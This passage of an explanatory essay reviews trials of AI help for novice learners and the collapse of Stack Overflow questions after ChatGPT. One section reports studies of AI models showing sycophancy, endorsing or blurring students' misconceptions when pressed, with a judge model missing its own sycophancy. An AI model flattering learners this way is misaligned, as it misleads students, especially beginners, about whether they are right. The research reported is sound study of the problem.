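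Private practice could even make simple questions harder to ask in public. If everyone can put an easy question to an AI, a student who asks one in class reveals that she neither knows the answer nor has looked it up. She may hear "just ChatGPT that", as one of Hou and colleagues' interviewees reported. Harder questions are less risky because an AI is less likely to have settled them. Students who use AI to get past the basics may therefore find people easier to approach, but people may be less patient than before with students who still need a person to explain the basics.

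## What novices learn from AI help

A student may ask an AI far more questions than she would ask a person, but she benefits only if she learns from the answers. A corrected line gets her program running, but it doesn't show whether she understands why the value from `input()` needs converting. In the most informative trials, some people practise with AI and others without it, and then everyone takes the same test without AI. Researchers often report the difference between the groups' scores in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores are spread. A gain of 0.3 SD would move an average student to about the 62nd percentile of her class.

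AI users did worse than people without AI in some of these trials and better in others. The results depend partly on whether people got executive help, such as a finished answer, or instrumental help, such as a hint or an explanation.

### Finished answers

The best-known warning comes from *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. Some practised with an ordinary GPT-4 assistant that would solve problems for them. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reports that these students did 48% better than students without AI on the practice problems, but 17% worse on a later exam that everyone took without AI.

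Fifteen minutes of AI help can have a similar effect. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three experiments with 1,222 people. In the largest, American adults solved fraction problems such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 11 problems. The solutions were already loaded, so people could get one by typing "answer?" The researchers then removed the sidebar without warning and set three more problems. The group that had used it solved 71% of these, compared with 77% for the group that never had AI.

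Liu and colleagues also asked the people with AI how they had used it:

| Use of the AI | People | Final problems solved | Final problems skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| No AI available | 277 | 77% | 7% |

The people who took answers did worst and gave up most often, but they had chosen to use the AI that way. The 37 who ignored the AI scored 12 points higher than the 277 who had none, though both groups worked alone. The 37 were probably more able or more determined to begin with, although the groups had done about equally well on an easy test beforehand. People who asked for hints may have differed from the answer-takers in the same way, and even so they did no better than people without AI.

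Most of these adults already knew how to work with fractions, and their pay didn't depend on getting the problems right, so the experiment shows more about practice and persistence than about learning something new. Fan describes a longer-lasting loss in Barcaui's trial of 120 students. Students who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than the others on a surprise test 45 days later.

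### Programmers with an unfamiliar library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested 52 people who wrote Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a library for running several tasks at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two programming tasks. Half could use a GPT-4o-based assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

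The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, which is about 15% of the marks, though Shen and Tamkin call it 17%. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code. People without AI had met more errors during the tasks and had to fix them, which probably taught them how to find faults. AI users weren't significantly faster on average, but all of them finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

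Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups:

| How people used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked a question or two, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it find or check errors again and again | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
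| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

The 12 people in the bottom three rows averaged about 69%, close to the score of people without AI. Those in the top three averaged about 33%. Again, people chose their own approach, and an average of two people's scores means little. But the last row suggests that someone can still learn from a finished answer if she then asks why it works. The third row is a warning for a student who pastes one error message after another into a chatbot. She may feel that she is debugging, but the AI is doing the part that would teach her.

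The participants were new to Trio but already knew how to program. Only four of the 52 had three years' experience or less, so the trial provides little evidence about people just starting to program, though AI users scored lower at every level of experience.

### Explanations and guided practice

AI can also raise the scores people later achieve without it. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates learned about an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay on it under supervision, with or without AI. According to Fan, of the 211 students, those with AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test they took unaided. Most of the gain remained a week later. It came mainly from students who had asked the AI to explain concepts, while those who had it generate text lost their advantage once they no longer had the AI.

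The gains were much larger in a physics trial with 194 Harvard undergraduates. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared a custom AI tutor with a class in which experienced instructors had students work on problems together. Each student learned one topic from the tutor and another in class. The median test score was 4.5 after the AI lesson and 3.5 after the class. The advantage was between 0.73 and 1.3 SD, depending on how it was calculated. Students also typically spent less time on the AI lesson, 49 minutes instead of about an hour. But they took the test right after a single lesson, so they may have forgotten much of it by the end of term.

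*StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutoring with human tutoring and with no tutoring for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate courses. Both kinds of tutor saw the student's mistakes on a practice test before the lesson, but neither saw the final questions. The gains from AI and human tutoring were equivalent, which the study defined as differing by less than a quarter of a standard deviation.

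Li, Bray and colleagues published the largest trial in universities, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, in November 2026. It included 7,200 students in 55 classes, in subjects such as statistics and data analysis. Each instructor designed an AI tool for the course, and the researchers randomly assigned classes to get their tools immediately or after waiting at least a term. Many of the tools were coaches that asked students questions, or tutors that set practice problems and gave feedback. Others simulated a business or played the part of a client.

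Li and colleagues found that exam scores rose by 0.32 SD in an analysis of individual students (plausible range 0.06 to 0.59) and by 0.26 SD in an analysis of whole classes. Instructors supervised these exams in person, so students couldn't have used AI to answer them. Li and colleagues excluded ten class-terms whose exams weren't supervised this way. They hadn't registered this decision in advance, but it makes the results easier to trust.

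Students in the waiting classes could still use ChatGPT on their own, so the trial suggests that a tool built for the course teaches more than whatever students would otherwise have used. It doesn't show that using AI is better than not using it. It also can't show which features mattered, because the instructors built 33 kinds of activity and typically combined several. Li and colleagues also say that another 2026 university trial found harm from a tutor the instructors hadn't designed themselves.

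Averaging the results of such studies is also inconclusive. Mahmoud describes a 2026 meta-analysis of AI in science and mathematics teaching that found a positive average effect, but the effect disappeared after a correction for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print favourable results.

### Learners who would otherwise be stuck

Nobody appears to have published separate trial results for anxious learners, or for people who avoided asking questions before they had AI. Li and colleagues' trial was too small even to compare the different kinds of tool. One of their instructors noticed that "some people used it a lot, while the rest used it once", but nobody knows whether the heavy users were students who had previously kept quiet.

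This matters because a finished answer may affect such people differently. Suppose a student will remember a fix next week 70% of the time if she worked it out herself, 30% if she read the answer, and 5% if she gave up. If she can solve nine problems in ten alone, she will remember about 64% of the fixes without help:

0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 5% = 63.5%

Reading every answer would cut this to 30%. But if she can solve only two in ten problems alone, she will remember 18% without help, so reading the answers would improve her results. A beginner who is stuck and too frightened to ask anyone may be in this position. These numbers are invented, and a good hint might help her more than either reading the answers or working without help. But a trial in which most people can solve the problems alone will probably not detect this kind of benefit to those who can't.

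There is more evidence about weak learners than about silent ones. The Tennessee pupils who rarely consulted Khanmigo were in remedial mathematics sessions. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), the study of that trial, reports that using Khan Academy with the tutor raised scores by about 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year. It estimates that a full year of active use would have raised them by 0.14 SD, the figure Khan focuses on in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. But earlier studies of Khan Academy without AI found similar gains, so the AI may have added nothing.

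Even a patient tutor can't do much for someone who doesn't respond to its questions. The pupils messaged Khanmigo in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. When they did, they mostly sent a bare answer or clicked on a suggested prompt, and Chalkbeat reports that many tried to talk it into giving them the solution.

Two other studies suggest that AI helps strong learners more than weak ones. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. People whose practice looked more reliant on AI improved more slowly, except for those who had qualified for elite competitions. This is a correlation, and it relies on guesses about who used AI, based on people's records. Mahmoud also describes a 2024 study in which some beginners used AI to work faster and ignored its bad suggestions, while struggling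 beginners followed those suggestions and overestimated how much they understood.

Even successful trials often recruit people who are unlike the beginners who avoid asking questions. The Hechinger Report describes a trial in Taiwan where every student in an optional Python course had the same AI tutor, and the researchers tested whether it helped to adapt the order of the problems to each student. Many of the volunteers were highly motivated and had programmed before.

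### When the learner needs an objection

Early AI assistants were polite but often wrong. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir et al., 2024) found incorrect information in 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions from the site. Readers still preferred ChatGPT's answers 35% of the time because they were thorough and well written, and overlooked the errors in 39% of cases. Today's models are far more accurate and can easily answer a question like the one about `input()`. Questions from specialised courses can still be harder. One instructor in Li and colleagues' trial never released the planned tool because its answers weren't accurate enough and there was no time to improve them.

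A correct answer can also lead a novice to a worse solution. Suppose the student now wants to average twenty test scores, and asks how to make Python create variables called `score1`, `score2` and so on in a loop. Python can do this, and an assistant that takes the question literally will show her how. An experienced forum user would probably ask what she was trying to do. Once she mentioned the average, they would tell her to keep the scores in a list, which is simpler and what programmers normally do.

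Programmers call this an XY problem. She wants X, has decided that Y is the way to get it, and asks only about Y. This is why Raymond and Moen tell people to describe their goal. She may find the forum user's question irritating, since it delays the answer and implies that she is confused, but it is the most useful question anyone could ask her. A good AI assistant may also suggest the list. But the trials measured test scores, so they don't show how often an AI notices that a learner is solving the wrong problem.

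Learners also need to be told when they are mistaken, but AI models tend towards sycophancy, agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, tested this with simulated students in six subjects, including computer science. Each student stated a misconception, received a reply and then pushed back. Some pleaded, "please don't tell me I'm wrong," some said their notes proved them right, and some used impressive but irrelevant jargon.

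GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each endorsed or blurred the misconception in about 14% of their second replies. The plea is the kind of pressure a frightened beginner is most likely to apply. GPT-5.2 endorsed or blurred the misconception 18.1% of the time in response to it, its highest rate under any pressure, while Claude did so 8.9% of the time, its lowest. How confidently the student had stated the misconception made little difference to GPT-5.2's rate. When the pressure was jargon, Claude's rate was highest, at 27%, if the student had sounded unsure.

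The true rate may be higher than 14%. The same two models acted as judges, and GPT-5.2 found no sycophancy in its own replies. Kasneci and Kasneci therefore decided the 530 cases where the judges disagreed, and found sycophancy in 520. They also checked 98 replies that both judges had passed, and found sycophancy in ten. If the same share holds for all the replies that both judges passed, the overall rate would be about 23%.

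However, Kasneci and Kasneci scored only the second reply, and every student pushed back, so the figures don't show how often pressure changed the model's answer. The researchers also didn't measure whether real students came to believe the misconceptions. Newer models have since replaced both of those tested and may behave differently.

If sycophancy affects learning, it will probably harm beginners most. An assistant that agrees with everything would give false reassurance on 10 answers in 100 to a student who is right 90% of the time, and on 60 in 100 to one who is right 40% of the time. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) similarly warns that students may defer to the AI's feedback without realising that it depends on what they wrote earlier.

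An AI that doesn't judge novices may also never refuse to help them. A teaching assistant who has fixed a student's code three times will probably make her try the fourth fix herself. Liu and colleagues open with a similar scene and argue that current AI systems lack a mentor's concern for how repeated help affects the learner. Most requests don't call for a refusal, though. In the cybersecurity course that Tompkins and colleagues studied, only 3.5% of messages asked outright for the solution.

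### Hints first, and candid correction

Developers can reply that these are faults of general chatbots, and that a tutor which gives hints first and corrects mistakes candidly would avoid them. Bastani and colleagues tested the hints by giving a third group of their mathematics students a version of GPT-4 instructed to offer hints instead of solutions. This group did 127% better in practice than students without AI, and Fan reports no detectable loss in the exam. The hints seem to have prevented most or all of the harm, but they didn't help students do better in the exam than those who had no AI.

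In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) suggest that those students may have lost interest once they realised the tutor wouldn't give them answers. In their own trial, with more than 6,000 Tennessee middle-school pupils, the researchers tried to give pupils a reason to want hints. Some pupils had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on, so copying one answer would leave them stuck on the next question.

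A week later, among pupils who had to follow this rule, those with an AI tutor scored about three percentage points higher on the first topic they had practised than those using the same software without AI. Scores did not differ on the equivalent topic they hadn't practised. The gain was only marginally significant, but it came from one class session and was about as large as the benefit of practising the topic at all. The tutor slowed pupils down, but they were more likely to get the next attempt right after a mistake.

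Other evidence suggests that access to a tutor can be restricted too much. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, randomly divided 334 university students who were preparing for an exam into three groups. One had only a textbook, one could use an AI tutor after reading alone for a while, and one could use it throughout. Students with either form of access scored 0.23 SD higher than those with only the textbook, and those with unlimited access scored 0.21 SD higher than those who had to wait. This counts against the idea that making help harder to get always improves learning. It doesn't show that finished answers are better than hints, because the restriction was on when students could ask, not on what the tutor would tell them.

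A student who can't use a hint needs something more direct. Fan describes a semester-long trial by Alsaiari and colleagues, in which 329 students received different kinds of AI feedback on their work. Students whose feedback told them what to change had about three times the odds of revising their work as students whose feedback only prompted them to reflect. Feedback that did both worked best. The beginners who got only reflective prompts often didn't act on them. Revising isn't the same as learning, but a student who doesn't know what a type is will learn little from the hint "What kind of value does `input()` return?"

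*Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) shows what a compromise might look like. An ordinary AI tutor gave a direct answer in 50.7% of its replies. A version instructed never to give direct answers asked a question in every reply, whatever the student's difficulty. A third, more flexible tutor gave direct answers 19.3% of the time. When a chemistry student misunderstood the average mass of two isotopes, this tutor said that the average must lie between the two masses, then asked a question. For the `input()` error, a tutor like this might say that `input()` always returns text and ask how she could turn text into a number.

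Seeing the answer early can also be useful. The Chinese pupils in Feng and colleagues' study disliked long sequences of questions when they had homework to finish. They often looked at the final answer first to see whether they had gone wrong, then decided which steps to read. A rule against giving answers would treat them like pupils who only wanted to copy. Such a rule is also hard to enforce. One instructor in Li and colleagues' study rewrote an AI tutor's instructions several times, but "it kept giving out details and answering discussion questions".

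Hints can prevent harm, and a well-designed tutor can sometimes improve learning, but no single rule about when to give answers suits every learner. The case for candid correction is less certain, because none of these trials compared a candid tutor with a flattering one. Kasneci and Kasneci acknowledge that strong correction makes some learners give up, and frightened beginners may be among them. But they may find correction easier to take from an AI, since some students in Vu and colleagues' study felt less pressure when they thought their tutor was an AI.

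## What became of the public forums

As programmers took more of their questions to AI assistants, they almost stopped posting new ones on Stack Overflow. Anyone can count the site's questions in a public database, the Stack Exchange Data Explorer. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026), an article on a German website for IT professionals, lists these monthly totals:

| Month | New questions | Change since the row above |
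|---|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 | |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT appears) | 109,120 | −47% |
| December 2024 | 17,915 | −84% |
| December 2025 | 4,166 | −77% |
| September 2026 | 969 | −77% |

The last of these drops took only nine months. The monthly number of questions may now be settling at around 1,000, since users posted 1,019 in August and 808 in the first 24 days of October.

The database leaves out deleted questions. Users have had twelve years to delete questions from 2014, so people must have asked more than 207,169 that March, and the real fall is probably steeper than the table suggests. Recent totals also keep shrinking after the month ends. The count for July 2026 fell from 1,442 questions to 1,175, a drop of 19%. If September loses the same share, its total will fall below 800. The omission matters in a study of who dares to ask, because a beginner whose question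 was later deleted still asked it. The totals also leave out drafts that Staging Ground's reviewers turned back.

### The decline before ChatGPT

Questions fell by an average of about 7% a year between the peak and ChatGPT's release. If they had kept falling at that rate, users would still have posted about 82,000 in September 2026. The earlier decline therefore accounts for only about a quarter of the questions lost since November 2022, unless it was about to speed up even without ChatGPT. It had already sped up once, in June 2020, according to The Pragmatic Engineer.

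Many programmers blame the site's strictness. The September figure drew about 700 comments on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. According to KIberblick, many of them attributed the decline to quickly closed questions and a rough tone towards beginners. The dates don't fit this explanation perfectly, because monthly questions peaked three years after Atwood announced his sterner rules in 2011. But the rules may still be to blame, since a bad reputation takes time to spread, and someone put off in 2012 might otherwise have asked dozens of questions by 2020.

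Another possibility is that the site was running out of questions. It has kept about 24.14 million of them, according to *I Forgot About the Website I Used to Live On*, a former regular's farewell to it. Users close duplicates, so every good page leaves one fewer question to ask. A falling count would then be a sign that the founders' plan had worked. If this was the main cause, readers should have kept coming while the number of askers fell, but the monthly totals count only questions, so they can't show whether that happened. However, new languages and libraries produce new questions every year, so the archive is never complete.

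People also had other places to get help. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* describes developers joining programming groups on Discord and Telegram from around 2020, where asking was "much more easygoing". Others learned from videos. The date matches the faster fall, but this explanation is hard to separate from strictness, since people join a relaxed chat group partly because the alternative is unpleasant. Those who moved to Discord still asked in front of other people, so for them a kinder audience was enough.

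### The first six months of ChatGPT

Two studies from 2024 estimated how much of the next decline ChatGPT caused. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared Stack Overflow with four sites whose users had less reason or opportunity to switch to ChatGPT. Stack Overflow's Russian-language version and Segmentfault, a Chinese programming site, were included because OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT in Russia or China. Mathematics and MathOverflow were included because ChatGPT was then poor at advanced mathematics. The study used a difference-in-differences design, as Santos and colleagues did in their study of the "new contributor" label, but the comparison was with other websites instead of an earlier year.

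Relative to those sites, posts on Stack Overflow, counting both questions and answers, fell by an average of 15% over the six months after ChatGPT's release. The gap had reached about 25% by the end of April 2023. Questions alone fell by an average of 10%, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Some people in Russia and China used ChatGPT anyway, so del Rio-Chanona and colleagues treat 25% as a minimum.

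Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, compared the number of questions on Stack Overflow's 50 most popular topics from October 2022 to mid-March 2023 with the number in the same months a year earlier. They too found a marked fall, which del Rio-Chanona and colleagues put at roughly 20% within 15 weeks. Burtch and colleagues acknowledge that this design cannot separate ChatGPT's effect from that of anything else that happened to the site that winter.

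Comparisons like this can mislead. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, ran the same analysis at ChatGPT's launch and at 66 earlier dates when nothing had launched. Posts to Reddit's curiosity forums, where people ask things for fun, fell by 18% relative to hobby forums after ChatGPT's launch, but they had already been falling by about 18% a year for at least five years. Ibrahim and Zaki argue that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues could have mistaken a problem specific to Stack Overflow for an effect of ChatGPT. That concern is reasonable for the 25% estimate, although the estimate held up when del Rio-Chanona and colleagues allowed for each site's earlier trend. A decline at the earlier rate could not produce a fall of 99%.

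### Speed or relief from judgement

ChatGPT was both fast and free of judgement from the day it launched, so the timing alone can't show how much each affected the forums. Some of the details help a little.

Readers left Stack Overflow as well as askers. Burtch and colleagues estimated how many people would have visited the site without ChatGPT, using a group of other popular websites whose combined traffic had closely tracked Stack Overflow's before ChatGPT launched. About a million fewer people came each day than estimated, a loss of 12%. Most visitors only ever read, and nobody on the site judges a person for reading, so their departure must have had more to do with getting an answer quickly, or one that fitted their own program, than with avoiding judgment.

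The topics with the largest falls in activity are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Both studies found larger falls for widely used languages such as Python, for which ChatGPT had plenty of training material. Burtch and colleagues found that questions about Docker and Amazon's cloud services, where the answer often depends on a firm's own set-up, fell less. People evidently switched where the AI was most useful. But Python is also a language many beginners start with, so fear of judgement may have been more common there too.

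Burtch and colleagues found no decline in Reddit forums on the same programming topics as Stack Overflow. ChatGPT was just as good at Python for users of either site, so its quality alone can't explain why only Stack Overflow shrank. They credit Reddit's "social fabric", meaning that people also go there for company. A gentler reception may also have helped. However, Reddit users also post news and opinions, which ChatGPT doesn't replace. The data also stop in March 2023, when many programmers had barely tried ChatGPT.

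Ibrahim and Zaki studied Reddit over a longer period, but looked at forums outside programming. They compared 26 advice forums, on subjects such as law, personal finance and technical support, with 90 hobby forums, on subjects such as knitting. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, posts to the advice forums rose by 5% relative to the hobby forums, and the results rule out a fall of more than 3.4%. In 2024 and 2025, posts were 24% higher than before ChatGPT. Google may have contributed to that later rise, since it signed a licensing deal with Reddit and changed its search results during the period. There doesn't seem to have been a large fall in human-written posts offset by AI-written ones, because the AI-written share rose only two or three percentage points more in the advice forums than in the hobby forums.

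Many people kept asking strangers for advice publicly on Reddit when they could have asked an AI in private. This suggests that the wish to avoid an audience isn't enough on its own to empty a forum, although conditions on Reddit differ from those on Stack Overflow.

### Did the newcomers leave first?

The two studies of Stack Overflow seem to disagree about newcomers. Burtch and colleagues found that the average age of the accounts asking questions rose after ChatGPT appeared, and concluded that newer users were leaving. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues grouped posts by how many times the writer had posted before, and compared each group with similar posts on three of their four comparison sites:

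| Writer's earlier posts | Estimated change in posts |
|---|---|
| None | −8% |
| 1 to 10 | −22% |
| 11 to 100 | −22% |
| More than 100 | −15% |

Posting by first-time posters fell least. Both results can be right, because an account's age doesn't show whether its owner has posted before. Someone who registered in 2016 to save useful pages and asked her first question in 2023 has an old account and no earlier posts. Someone who joined in September 2022 and asked four questions by November has a new account but is counted in the second row. If most of the people who left were like the second user, the average account would get older while first posts hardly fell. The studies also used different comparisons, and only the table includes answers, so del Rio-Chanona and colleagues call for more work.

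Neither study identified beginners at programming. A first-time poster may be a developer with twenty years' experience, and Stack Overflow's data don't record who was afraid to ask. The people most afraid of being judged weren't posting, so any relief they found in ChatGPT would appear only in an AI company's logs, not as a fall in posts. The table shows that people with dozens of posts, who knew the rules and presumably feared them less, cut back as much as those with only a few. However, experienced users cut their answers more than their questions, and the drop in answers may have had a different cause.

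### Why experts stop answering

Kenny Ching, a researcher at the University of Auckland's business school, tracked 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors over 17 months. InfrastructureNews' *Non-expert contributions look increasingly similar* (2026) reports that less established contributors tended to leave first, but that their departures didn't speed up much after 2022. Departures among high-reputation users did speed up, steadily closing the gap, though this doesn't mean that more high-reputation users left than less established ones.

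Ching explains this by "signal compression", which applies the earlier signalling argument to answers instead of questions. Suppose that experts write 90 of every 100 good answers on a forum, so a reader can be 90% sure that an expert wrote any one of them. AI then lets other people produce another 100 answers that look just as good. Now experts write only 90 of every 200, so the reader's confidence falls to 45% and experts get half as much credit for the same work.

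Experts had other reasons to leave. Fewer people were asking questions, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suggest that answering became less worthwhile because fewer developers were there to notice. Within a week of ChatGPT's release, Stack Overflow banned answers written by it, which should have protected the experts' signal somewhat if users obeyed the ban. The departures alone don't show which reason mattered most.

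When experts leave, the forum gets worse for anyone still asking, which may be why questions kept collapsing after most programmers had taken up AI. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share of surveyed developers using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. The share not using them therefore fell by a little under half between 2024 and 2025, while questions fell by 77% from December 2024 to December 2025. Even if only people without AI had been posting, their shrinking number wouldn't explain a fall that large. People who had been using both AI and the forum must also have stopped posting, because of better AI models, fewer answerers, or both.

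### The company's reply

On 29 October 2026, the day after the September count reached Hacker News, Stack Overflow published "The reports of Stack Overflow's death are greatly exaggerated". The company's senior vice-president of community writes, in the extract in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), that predictions of the site's death "confuse a change in how people access knowledge with the disappearance of the knowledge". Developers now see the site's answers inside other tools, because AI companies use those answers to train models and look things up. The company also sells software that organises firms' internal knowledge, and describes the public site as only one part of its business.

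The reply mostly defends the company and the archive, and it is reasonable on both counts. It doesn't dispute the number of new questions. An AI assistant can keep using a good answer from 2013 indefinitely, but the reply doesn't explain who will write the equivalent for software released next year.

The reply also cites the company's 2026 survey of developers. *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (Stack Overflow, 2026) reports that 64% of respondents visit the site less often for simple questions, and 16% visit more often to check the source of an AI's answer. When they need an answer, 83% search online and 70% ask an AI. Convenience could explain the 64%, but some of those people may also have been glad to avoid the comments. The survey probably understates the change. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note that its 2023 edition found respondents through Stack Overflow and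 related sites. People who have stopped visiting are harder to reach that way.

The reply adds that developers now ask more advanced questions, and independent evidence supports this. *Stack Overflow is not dead yet* (2026) concludes that ChatGPT "effectively raised the bar" for questions on the site, as people bring their harder problems there. Burtch and colleagues had seen signs of this within months, although they measured complexity only by the share of words with six or more letters. A specialist might welcome the change, but it makes the student with the `input()` error even less likely to ask on the forum, since her question would stand out more.

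### What a private answer leaves behind

If a solution on Stack Overflow stops working in version 3, another user can add a comment to warn later readers, but nobody can do that for an answer in a private chat. KIberblick describes the effect inside a software team, where five people may now ask their AI assistants the same question and get five slightly different answers. It argues that beginners lose most, because they used to get started in a subject by reading other people's questions.

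A correction posted on a public forum could save later readers time. In a hypothetical case, a library renames a command, and an AI assistant trained on older material keeps suggesting the old name. If 200 people ask the assistant about it and each spends ten minutes finding out why the suggestion fails, they spend about 33 hours in total. On a forum, the first person would spend the same ten minutes and post a note. If the other 199 each took a minute to find and read it, the total would be about three and a half hours. The difference shrinks if the assistant checks the current documentation or runs the code before replying. Without such a check, each person has to discover the mistake alone, and a novice may think she made it herself.

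Experienced users can protect themselves from AI errors to some extent. In the 2026 survey (Stack Overflow, 2026), 48% said they trust AI output when they can easily verify it. Beginners often can't verify it, and other programmers used to do part of that checking for them in comments, which were sometimes rude.

AI models learn much of their programming from public questions and answers, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues worry that having fewer new ones will also hamper later models. Private chats with an assistant contain similar material, but it belongs to the company that runs the assistant. A company with many users can therefore learn from their problems, while its competitors and the public can't. TechRadar's *Quality decays exponentially following AI arrival* expects AI companies to look for substitutes in these chats and in places like Slack and Discord. Those might keep the models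 up to date, but beginners couldn't search them.

### The case that little is lost

In Coding Horror's *You Can't "Vibe Code" Love*, Atwood writes that it is "fine" for AI models to intercept most or all of the common programming questions, because this fits the site's higher-level goals. The archive he cared about is still there, under a licence that lets others reuse it. Repeated questions about `input()` added nothing to it. If an AI answers them, students get help with their own programs and experts don't have to close duplicates.

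Fears that AI models would suffer from losing forum questions as training data have also not come true so far. The models became much better at programming while new questions were drying up, so they can't have depended on a steady supply of them. They can learn from documentation and published code, and a coding agent can run a program to see whether its answer works. The former regular who wrote *I Forgot About the Website I Used to Live On* finds AI's answers faster and more accurate than the old ones, though with "nobody behind them".

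This argument is strongest for common questions, but other questions disappeared too. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues checked the scores that posts received five weeks after publication. If only weak questions had moved to ChatGPT, the share of posts with negative scores should have fallen, but it hardly changed. The later evidence of harder questions suggests that some sorting by difficulty did eventually happen. Still, 969 questions a month is about 32 a day across all programming languages and tools, which is very few even if they are all excellent.

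New kinds of public record may replace some of what has been lost. Many open-source projects answer questions in public on GitHub, where programmers share code, and KIberblick urges its readers to ask there. Stack Overflow is also testing an exchange where AI agents post their findings for other agents to use. According to PHP Architect's *My AI Agent Posts to Stack Overflow Now, with Alex Lato*, the agents use short "Today I Learned" notes more than questions and answers. If the exchange works, one agent's correction could reach everyone whose assistant reads it there, which would save the two hundred people with the renamed command most of their 33 hours.

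The old forum pages about the `input()` error will stay useful for as long as Python treats typed numbers as text. An AI assistant may well know a library released this year, but if it gets something wrong, a student new to the library is much less likely than a beginner in 2014 to find a page where someone has already pointed out the mistake.
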